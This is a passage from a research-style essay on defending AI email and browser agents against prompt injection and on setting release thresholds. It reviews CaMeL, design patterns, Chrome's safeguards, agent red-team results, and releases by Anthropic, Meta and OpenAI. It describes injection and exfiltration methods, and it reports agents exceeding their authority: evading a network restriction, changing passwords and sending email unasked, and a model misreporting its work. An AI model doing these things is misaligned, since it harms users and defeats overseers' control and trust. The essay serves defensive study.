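Some products already offer some of these limits. According to the Frontier Model Forum, users of the Model Context Protocol can grant one-time access to sensitive information, and some developers offer a "logged out" mode in which an agent browses without the user's credentials. That mode would have stopped the attack on Comet, which depended on the victim being signed in to Gmail.

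The forum considers it an open research question how to grant a permission only when a task needs it and revoke it immediately afterwards. Recurring jobs make this difficult. Someone who wants her calendar updated from her inbox every morning doesn't want to grant access each time, but if the permission renews automatically, a hijacker only has to wait until the next day to use it.

### How CaMeL handles an email request

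Least privilege restricts every task in the same way, but the assistant needs different powers for different requests. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, sets the limits based on each request. Each value carries labels, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it.

The design builds on the idea in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). A privileged model plans the work and never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools.

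Suppose the user asks the assistant to send her signed lease to the address her landlord gave in his last email. The privileged model receives this request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. Simplified, it might look like this:

```
message = latest_email(sender="landlord")
address = quarantined_model("Which address should the lease go to?", message)
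lease = find_file("signed lease")
send_email(to=address, attachment=lease)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the landlord's email and stores it under the name "message" without showing it to the privileged model. If the email contains a hidden command to forward the whole inbox, the command has no effect on the program, which is already written and has no step that forwards the inbox.

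In the second line, the quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The hidden text might get the model to return the attacker's address instead of the landlord's. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that separating the two models protects the choice of actions but not the data that goes into them.

The labels deal with this second problem. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from an email and that the lease is private. Before it runs the last line, it calls a policy, a small function that receives the requested action, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the action. A sensible policy would deny a request to send a private file to an address that came from outside text. According to TechSpot, the system in such cases either blocks the action or asks the user to confirm it.

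The policy would also block the request if the landlord really had a new address, because that address would still come from an email and the interpreter records only its source, not whether it is correct. The user still has to check the address, but the software prompts her about the one value that could send her lease to a thief.

CaMeL checks an action against its policies only when the program reaches that action, so the assistant may already have done half the job. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore built an extension that examines the whole program before any of it runs. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, such as sending a contract without prior approval, it describes the path to the privileged model and requests a corrected program. Rules that depend on the actual address can still be checked only when the program runs.

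### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models, from the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to Claude Fable 5. In the systems they tested, one agent passes parts of a job to specialised agents. They set no policies, so only the fixed program protected each agent.

On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the agents' success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the program was set before the agent had seen any data. An ordinary agent can try something else when a result is unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths already in its program.

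To measure security, the researchers adapted AgentDojo to groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. With CaMeL, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 12.9 percent to 0.2 percent. It fell most for GPT-4.1, from 36.1 to 0.5 percent. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so on this test CaMeL made it less useful with no measurable gain in security. But these were fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 was much easier to hijack in the Gray Swan test.

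CaMeL does better than other defences when attackers adapt. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark that keeps rewriting its attacks to get past each defence it tests. CaMeL and another design, ROPE, had the strongest results. Both restrict where an action's inputs may come from instead of looking for malicious text. The benchmark gives single estimates without confidence intervals, but the result fits what Nasr and colleagues found about filters.

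CaMeL's security depends heavily on its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby, Gordon and Sands, reports that with policies switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against a CaMeL agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a much lower rate, also without policies, probably because they used different attacks. A fixed program stops an attack that needs a new action, but does little against one that corrupts the data in a planned action. With policies switched on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent's usefulness collapsed. The full design therefore probably loses more usefulness than Peters-Gill and colleagues measured.

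Some attacks can still succeed against CaMeL. If the user asks the assistant to pay the bill in an attached document, the document is supposed to determine the payment, so a criminal who wrote it gets the money. CaMeL is not designed to stop this kind of attack. In two trials without policies, the agent had to follow a file's instructions exactly, so it wrote a program that carried out whatever the file contained, which gave the attacker the control that CaMeL was supposed to remove.

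An attacker can also choose among the paths that a program already contains. If the program sends one reply to urgent mail and another to the rest, the attacker can get the urgent reply by making his email look urgent. And when the user is the one committing fraud, CaMeL turns his request into a program as it would any other.

Connecting several protected agents creates another vulnerability. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system of three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents safely treated the text as data, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

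The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels. With that change, none of the 949 attacks succeeded on any of the five models, but the agents lost another 3.2 points on the maintenance tasks. The fix is incomplete because it uses CaMeL's original interpreter, which can miss cases where untrusted data affects a value indirectly.

### Few signs of CaMeL in products

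Willison (2025) welcomed the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of what he considered alarmingly little progress. A security vendor later published Pignati's (2026) blog post *Ten Months After CaMeL, Where Are the Secure AI Agents?* By October 2026, no widely used product appeared to run the complete design.

One of its designers, Ilia Shumailov, left Google DeepMind and now runs a company that builds tools to secure agents, according to the notice for his talk *Is it even possible to defend AI agents against attacks in practice?* (2025). He therefore has a commercial interest in the approach. He is also one of Peters-Gill's co-authors, though their results do not make the approach look convenient.

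Reduced usefulness probably explains much of the slow adoption. A developer also has to describe in advance exactly what every tool returns, because the privileged model writes its program without access to the results. This is manageable for a mailbox and a calendar, but harder for an agent that has to handle any web page a user might visit.

### Simpler patterns

A developer can get some of CaMeL's protection with much less work. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

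| Pattern | How it works | What malicious text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text | Change the contents of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly sorted |
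| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Distort the draft that the second model writes |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Affect the first step, before the removal |

The simplest patterns are the safest, but they are little use for email. An assistant that never sees the results of its actions can open the inbox but can't summarise it. Map-reduce would work for a narrow job such as finding this month's invoices, because a malicious message could at worst be wrongly counted as an invoice. Context minimisation is aimed at malicious text in the user's own request.

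Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that planning first, writing a program or using two models would make a general email assistant only slightly less useful, because its sequence of actions should rarely depend on an email's content. Results from Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that this is too optimistic, at least for complicated work, because fixed plans caused most of their agents' failures.

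A fixed plan can still leave an attacker a lot of freedom, as one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' own examples shows. The user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The plan is to read the message, search the mailbox and send a reply, and hidden text can't add a step. But the sender's message determines what the assistant searches for. An attacker who sends the message can have the assistant look up something confidential and hide it in the reply in invisible characters.

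### Google's design for Chrome

Google took a looser approach with the agent in its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planning model that reads web pages directly, so a malicious page can influence it. Google added checks around the model.

The first check is a separate model called the User Alignment Critic. It compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto the action. It receives only a description of the action, never the web page, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. Parker says the two-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this arrangement. But the critic is still a language model making a judgement, and an attacker may already be influencing the planner it checks.

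Another check limits which sites the agent can use for each task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. These lists extend the long-standing separation between sites, which Comet's agent got around. An agent summarising a Reddit discussion would have no reason to open Gmail, so the attack on Comet should fail. The browser can enforce the lists deterministically, but a model, a variant of the critic, helps decide which sites are relevant. Google began with a simpler version that had only the list of sites where the agent may both read and act.

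Some of the other protections don't depend on a model's judgement. Chrome lets the agent open a web address written by the model only if it is a known public address, which blocks attempts to leak a stolen password by adding it to the end of an address. Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits any site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" and either ask for permission or let the user complete the last step.

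These limits are better suited to shopping than to email. A stranger's message and the user's private mail are on the same site, so a list of permitted sites can't separate them. If the user asks the agent to answer her mail in Gmail, someone who hijacks the agent can read her messages and write to her colleagues without using any other site. The remaining protections are a classifier that scans pages for prompt injection, the critic, and the request for her approval.

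### Tests of four agents like OpenClaw

A control that looks strong in design can fail because of how it is built. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested the protections of four open-source agents in May 2026. They compare an agent's model to an untrusted person using a computer. An operating system has to protect itself whatever that person does, and they argue that the software around a model should protect itself whatever the model does.

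The researchers chose OpenClaw and three alternatives. IronClaw is a rewrite that puts security first, Nanobot has a deliberately small core, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. They mostly kept the recommended default settings and turned on Nanobot's sandbox, as its documentation advises.

The researchers designed 16 attacks. In some, the attacker was another person with permission to message the agent, and in others the attacker supplied a malicious skill. Each agent ran in a virtual machine that the researchers reset before every test. A monitor in the operating system recorded what the agent did, such as writing to a protected file, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the agent's replies. They counted an attack as successful if it worked within three tries. A few attacks didn't apply to every agent.

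| What the attacker tried to do | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run extra commands or downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Reach data or memory belonging to other users or skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Get at the agent's own code, settings or passwords | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Message strangers or open any web page | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
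| Erase or evade the logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxes stopped most attacks on the code, settings and passwords of the agents that had them, though small mistakes still let the researchers change IronClaw's settings and extract NemoClaw's standing instructions. OpenClaw has no sandbox by default, and all five of these attacks succeeded against it. Its auditing tool was also easy to fool because it searched skills for a dangerous command written in one particular way and missed every other valid form.

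No agent kept one user's secrets from another, and none refused to message a stranger on an attacker's behalf. The first failure matters only when several people share an agent, but the second would affect any email assistant. IronClaw was built with security first, but it still failed to stop seven of the 12 attacks that applied to it. Four more attacks didn't apply, partly because it has fewer features.

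Pirch and colleagues think established operating-system techniques could fix many of these flaws. Each skill could declare the permissions it needs, so that a weather skill couldn't read private mail. The software could give each tool only the data it requires, instead of putting everything into one shared text as all four agents now do. It could apply the same network rules to every tool, since an attacker blocked from the web will otherwise try email. Logs could allow additions but no deletions. Some of the four agents already have some of these protections, so just combining the existing ones would help.

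Of the flaws the researchers consider inherent, the clearest is the one that allows prompt injection. A processor can mark areas of memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there, but nobody has a reliable equivalent for a language model. The researchers also point out that a skill only describes how to reach a goal, and the model chooses the tools as it goes. The same skill can therefore lead to different actions each time it is used, which makes the skill hard to approve in advance.

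The researchers ran the main tests with Qwen3.5, an openly available model, and argue that the choice of model made little difference to many of the attacks. That seems too strong for OpenClaw, where switching to GPT-5.5 cut the number of successful attacks from 16 to 5. To save money, however, the researchers didn't adapt their prompts to the new model, as a determined attacker would. With IronClaw, the number fell only from 7 to 6. The better model gave real protection to OpenClaw, whose software had almost none, but an owner who relies on the model is still exposed if an attacker finds wording that works.

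### Approval prompts

When software can't determine whether an action is safe, developers often have it ask the user for approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is a fairly small burden for users of an email assistant, who expect it to send something and can read the draft on screen. Approval by voice on a smartwatch is much harder. The researchers also warn against skipping approval for emails within the same company, because someone who hijacks the assistant could use the exception to ask a colleague to ignore a security alert.

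Even a careful user can miss a changed account number or data hidden in invisible characters. The Frontier Model Forum worries that prompts people click through create an illusion of oversight. It adds that checking every output becomes impractical when several agents work in parallel. Pirch and colleagues expect agent users to tire of permission requests as phone users do, and note that malicious skills can exploit this fatigue.

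There is little good data on how often people approve an agent's actions without reading them, so the case against approval prompts depends mostly on reasoning and on experience with other software. The reasoning is fairly convincing. Suppose the assistant asks its user to approve 20 messages a day, and one message in a year of 250 working days is malicious. The other 4,999 would be harmless. Checking every message for 15 seconds would take her about 21 hours a year, and most people would stop reading long before then.

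Requesting her approval less often would help more than telling her to be careful. If ordinary software requested approval only for new recipients, attachments and changed bank details, and these made up 5 percent of her mail, she would see one request a day and spend about an hour a year on them. Each request could also show her the risky part, such as the old and new account numbers side by side.

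### How much usefulness to give up

Developers disagree about how much to limit an agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable safety guarantees while it depends on current language models, and would rather build agents that do fewer things. Google kept a general-purpose agent and accepted weaker guarantees. Parker explains that it is hard to get the balance right at first without seeing how the limits affect people's real tasks, and that Google will adjust them. This modest version of the argument for early release is reasonable as long as the early limits already stop the worst outcomes.

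People who want strict limits can cite OpenClaw, where every attack worked, while their opponents can cite CaMeL, whose usefulness fell sharply once its policies were on. Strict limits also stop protecting anyone if users switch them off because the agent fails at ordinary jobs.

The conflict may ease with time. Stronger models lost less usefulness when they had to plan ahead, presumably because they anticipate more of what could happen. *The LLMbda Calculus* also reports near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness for a system called RANDORI. If others can reproduce that result on real products, it would largely settle the dispute.

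The email assistant's developer can set different limits for different actions. Reading, searching and drafting need few limits if the assistant can't open arbitrary web addresses or load remote images. Sending can have strict limits, which a user who writes mostly to people she knows would rarely notice. They would constantly interrupt a salesperson who writes to 50 strangers a day, so her developer would have to rely more on classifiers and a daily cap.

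OpenClaw's users have a harder choice, because they want an agent that can install new skills and use any program on the computer. NemoClaw confines the whole agent so that it can keep those features, but 11 of the 16 attacks still worked. An owner can reduce the damage by giving the agent a spare computer and accounts with nothing valuable in them, but then the agent can't answer her real mail.

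## Deciding when a feature is safe enough to release

Some risk remains however tightly the developer limits its email assistant. A hijacker could still change the account number on an invoice, and even perfect test results don't rule out attacks better than the ones the testers tried. Security specialists call this residual risk, and someone has to decide whether it is low enough to release the send tool.

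To decide properly whether a feature is safe enough to release, the developer needs a pass mark set before testing, a named person who can refuse the release, a record of the residual risk, and conditions for withdrawing the feature. A document covering all four could fit on a page.

| What the decision needs | What the developer might write for the send tool |
|---|---|
| A pass mark | Testers can hijack the assistant in no more than 1 percent of 300 email scenarios, and it completes at least 85 percent of ordinary tasks |
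| A person who can refuse | The head of security, who doesn't report to the manager responsible for the launch date |
| A record of residual risk | A hijacker can still alter drafts to people the user knows, and the chief executive accepts this because the user approves each message |
| Conditions for withdrawal | The developer switches off sending for every customer after one confirmed theft of data, and retests the tool whenever the model changes |

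### Choosing the pass mark before the tests

Suppose the testers hijack the assistant in 4 percent of the scenarios. A developer with a written limit of 1 percent has to tighten the tool or hold it back. If there is no written limit, the developer can easily find reasons to accept 4 percent: a rival's assistant does worse, the previous version scored 9 percent, and most of the successful attacks used a kind of attachment that few customers open. These reasons may all be true, but they would have justified 6 percent just as easily. If the developer would have released the tool after any likely result, the test had no effect on the decision.

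A developer can also make its pass mark unreliable by retesting until the tool passes. Suppose the tool is actually vulnerable in 2 percent of scenarios, twice the limit. It has about a 15 percent chance of passing by luck. If the team makes an ineffective change after each failure and retests with 300 new scenarios, the tool has about a 55 percent chance of passing at least once in five rounds. The developer should therefore also limit the number of attempts in advance, or require a larger test after a failure.

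Pass marks sometimes need to change, because attackers improve and old tests become too easy. The developer can change the mark before the next round of testing and write down why.

### Accepting the risk, and taking the feature back

In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026) argues that only people with the authority to accept a risk should accept it. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, is advising companies that adopt agents. He warns that if they refuse every request, employees will connect agents to company systems without telling anyone. He also says that waiting for zero risk means waiting forever. He's right that no useful agent will ever reach zero risk, though the argument suits him because his employer sells agents.

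A record of residual risk can quickly go out of date. Anthropic built an agent to help its engineers deal with security incidents. The agent could read system logs, post in the company's Slack channels and draft reports. The worst outcome the security team could think of was that mildly sensitive log entries would end up in a restricted channel. In November 2025, the team moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause, noticed that no engineer had arrived yet, and asked a second agent, which could write code, to prepare a fix.

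A person reviewed the repair before it reached the live system, so the limits held. But the agent had in effect gained the ability to propose code changes, which nobody had given it. The team worked out how by reading the logs afterwards. Clinton concludes that limits should depend on what an agent can access rather than on what people believe the current model can do. He also thinks a quarterly review of the risk record is too slow for systems that change this fast. For the email assistant, a new model, a new tool or a connection to another agent should trigger a review.

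Withdrawal has to be fast as well. Clinton recommends a single switch that cuts off an agent's connections for all users, including those mid-session, along with narrower switches for particular groups or actions, but somebody still has to use them. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half more hours to stop the training run. A hijacked email assistant could write to many people in that time. The developer could have software suspend sending automatically when something looks badly wrong, and let a person decide whether to restore it.

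### Claude in Chrome

In a staged release, a developer opens a feature to larger and larger groups of users and decides at each step whether to continue. Anthropic's browser agent is one of the best-documented examples. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a similar approach to organisations that adopt agents.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan a Chrome extension that let Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. Without new safeguards, 23.6 percent of the attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without checking with the user. The new safeguards reduced the success rate to 11.2 percent. On a smaller set of attacks specific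 to browsers, such as instructions in invisible form fields, they reduced it from 35.7 percent to zero.

Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November and to its other paid plans on 18 December. By August 2026, it had dropped the beta label. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives much lower attack success rates, but the company had changed the tests, the safeguards and the agent's default autonomy since the pilot.

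| | Pilot, August 2025 | General release, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 Max subscribers | Anyone on a paid plan |
| Default autonomy | Claude asks before high-risk actions such as purchases | Claude acts without asking if a classifier judges the action safe |
| Main safeguards | Site permissions, blocked categories of site, improved instructions, early classifiers | A model with more training against attacks, probes that scan web content, a classifier that checks each action |
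| Test | 123 cases | Stronger attacks from professional testers |
| Attacks that succeeded without extra safeguards | 23.6 percent | 3.8 percent for Opus 5 |
| Attacks that succeeded with safeguards | 11.2 percent | None for Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Fable 5 |

The 11.2 percent and 0.3 percent success rates come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. Anthropic retired the original test after none of its attacks succeeded against the company's three newest models, even without the probes and classifiers. Replacing a test that has become too easy with a harder one is good practice, and it worked against Anthropic's interest in reporting low success rates.

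Anthropic also ran the new test on an older model, which allows one fair comparison and shows a real improvement. With the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, 16.7 percent of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The rate without the probes was 17.6 percent, so they barely helped. Opus 5 with the current safeguards resisted every attack in the same test.

This comparison also makes the release decisions of late 2025 look worse. Anthropic opened the extension to all its paying customers within a month of introducing Opus 4.5, when the best available protection would have failed against about one in six of these attacks. Anthropic didn't know this because the test it was using then was too easy. Most customers still had the protection of approval requests, which the test left out. But a developer that widens a release because attacks rarely succeeded in its tests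 should assume that they would succeed more often in a better test.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a pass mark for any of these steps. During the pilot, it wrote that it wanted the rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release. When it announced general availability, it said its defences gave it the confidence to go ahead. It may have had an internal pass mark, but outsiders can't tell whether the extension met one or Anthropic was simply satisfied with the results.

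### Was 11.2 percent low enough for a pilot?

Two days before the pilot, Simon Willison wrote that he expected the whole idea of a browser extension with an agent to be "fatally flawed". In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) called Anthropic's figure of 11.2 percent "a catastrophic failure rate". He credited Anthropic with the most open-eyed approach he had seen and noted that the rate applied to an autonomous mode the company didn't recommend, but he still thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about the risk.

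He was right that 11.2 percent was far too high for a product that anyone could install. Anthropic evidently agreed, since it limited the pilot to 1,000 people, asked for volunteers without sensitive set-ups, and advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites. The rate was more defensible for that group, because Anthropic could learn from the pilot how people browse and what malicious pages look like in practice.

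The later figures count against his prediction that nobody could build such a product safely, but they don't refute it, because he wants completely reliable protection and a fixed set of attacks can't demonstrate that. The attack success rate was 0.3 percent against Fable 5, although Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and considered them all low in severity. No attack succeeded against Mythos 5, but the two are the same underlying model, so the difference may just be chance.

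The classifier partly addresses Willison's worry about users, because it makes many of the decisions they used to make. But if an attack gets past the classifier, there may be no person left to stop it. In 2025, Anthropic measured its success rates in a mode that few people were supposed to use, and by 2026 something close to that mode had become the default. Users can still switch back to approving actions themselves.

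A lower attack success rate can still mean more victims if more people use the feature. Suppose each of the 1,000 pilot users had run the agent autonomously and met one attack. At 11.2 percent, attackers would have hijacked 112 of their agents. If a hypothetical million users (Anthropic doesn't give the actual number) each met one attack at 0.3 percent, attackers would hijack 3,000. A pass mark that was acceptable for the pilot may be much too generous for a general release, so a developer should set a stricter one for each wider stage of release.

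### What Meta's employees found in Hatch

Anthropic's attack tests measured hijacking. They would not have found overreach, which depends on the details of real accounts and on vague everyday requests, so a trial with employees is a better way to look for it.

Meta began using a personal agent called Hatch internally in early 2026. Meta modelled it on OpenClaw, and both agents could use a person's email, calendar, payments and other accounts. Kumari's *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers* summarises a report in The Information on what went wrong. In August, an employee complained that Hatch had accessed their Gmail and changed the password of an account on a health-tracking website without permission. Hatch also sent an email without permission, moved travel points into a hotel account when it was supposed to do something else, and revealed a password stored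 in a Gmail account. It directed another employee to place an order on a scam website.

The password change is a milder version of the account takeovers in the email assistant's threat model, but Hatch apparently made it without being hijacked. According to Kumari, Meta responded with a "hard gate" that makes the agent stop for approval before certain sensitive actions, a vault for password-reset links and login codes, and checks for fraudulent websites. The vault is probably the most useful of these, because it keeps the agent from seeing reset links it could misuse.

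Meta released the agent in the United States on 8 September under the name Muse. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a separate agent, the Sentinel, that has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse can use passwords without seeing them, and it asks the user before it sends an email or buys something. Users can let it read their mail without letting it send any. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed the system assuming Muse might be under attack, and that the company offers outsiders up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. Muse doesn't ask about everything, partly because Meta's executives worried that users would approve requests reflexively, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

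The trial worked in that employees found serious faults and Meta changed the design. Delaying the release also helped. Arab News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in US*, which carries Reuters reporting, quotes Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, as saying that Meta postponed a release in April to make the agent more secure. Without that delay, a customer rather than an employee might have lost control of a password in August.

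It is much less clear that Muse was ready in September. Shah said the extra work had let it "hit the minimum bar", without saying what the bar was. Employees were still reporting problems in the week of the launch. One said that the agent, when asked to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, had bypassed its guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos. Meta didn't comment on the specific incidents. Its leaders may have known about this fault and accepted it, or they may have released Muse before the report reached them. A public record of residual risks would have shown which.

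Meta's engineers also found flaws in the virtual machines that isolate each user's agent. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports that at least one flaw could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive internal databases. According to an internal post, the repairs began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of the work may have continued after the launch. An anonymous source at Meta told Koebler that teams had to fix the flaws without delaying the launch, and described the results as "half-baked protections". Meta says it is proud of its work to make Muse safe.

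Koebler points out that a rush like this isn't unusual before a major launch, and that an assessment is meant to find flaws beforehand. But the source's claim that the date was fixed is worrying, because if nobody could move it, the head of security had no real power to refuse.

Employee trials also have limits. Meta's staff understand agents better than most customers do, and colleagues may forgive faults that would anger a stranger. People who email the staff haven't agreed to take part. Criminals have little reason to target a product that only a few thousand people use, so Meta can learn much more from the trial about overreach than about hijacking.

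### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had intended for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with anyone. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work to the user.

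Some of this came from an improvement in the model's persistence. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less prone to stopping before a task is finished, which OpenAI calls laziness. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but the obstacle may be a deliberate limit. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

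The inaccurate reports are arguably worse than the overreach. If the email assistant sends a message it shouldn't have, the user can apologise and change a setting once she finds out. But if the assistant tells her it sent nothing, she has no reason to check. This is another reason for the harness, rather than the model, to keep the log.

OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes refuse to release a product it has paid for, for reasons unrelated to hijacking or catastrophic misuse. It's weaker evidence that the company has a fixed standard, because OpenAI published neither the model's scores nor the threshold it missed, and the reports mostly compare the model with its predecessor. Requiring each model to be no worse than the last works only if the last one was good enough. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, more likely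 than older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

The timing also made it easier than usual to refuse to release the model. OpenAI's agents had broken into several outside systems that year, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just called for slower development, so releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its authority would have been very hard to defend.

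Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will still use Astra's base model for later versions of GPT-6. The company plans to investigate what caused the problems and to train the model with rewards for the right behaviour. This could fix the tendency towards deceptive behaviour, or it could teach the model to behave well in situations that resemble the tests. OpenAI will need new tests to tell the difference.

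### Pause pledges and competitor clauses

A company that sets its own safety standard for release can also lower it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

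The pledge concerned the development of dangerous models rather than features like a send tool, but it was the same kind of promise. The case for changing it resembles the strongest argument for early release, that a cautious company may lose to careless ones. But the pledge was supposed to make a difference when companies were competing, since a company with a long lead can pause without falling behind.

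Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

For misuse, such a clause is reasonable when criminals can already get an equally capable agent from a rival. But like measuring uplift only against the latest product on the market, it lets each company use the other's product to justify relaxing its own safeguards further.

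The reasoning fails completely for hijacking. When a stranger takes over the email assistant, the victims are the developer's customers and the people who write to them. A rival's insecure assistant doesn't reduce the harm to these people, so it gives the developer no reason to accept a higher success rate for attacks. A developer could sensibly keep a competitor clause for some kinds of misuse and rule it out for everything else.

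### The problem with self-assessment

Even a company that keeps its pass mark may misjudge whether it has met that mark. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. The report relied partly on a survey about how people were using the company's model. METR judged that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. It criticised the survey's small sample and the wording and lack of detail of its questions. It also noted from its own earlier research that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

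Anthropic deserves some credit for letting an outsider publish this. Other arrangements gave the company under review more control. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the account, but readers still couldn't know whether anything was missing.

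Using independent testers also doesn't make the tests themselves better. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it's very hard to ensure that results are informative about situations beyond the ones tested. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as testers move from a model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. An email assistant is a whole system, so by her account its test results would be less accurate than those for the model alone.

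### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to keep their promises, on rather different terms.

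On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had moved into its offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged messages or, in general, the design of the models. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a removal went too far.

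METR has more freedom than any of Anthropic's other evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in a middle tier see less but can still publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

Anthropic has also appointed Accenture, a consulting firm whose independence is more doubtful. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Ross Anderson's warning about sellers who pay for their own tests applies here too, and METR's arrangement avoids more of this conflict of interest.

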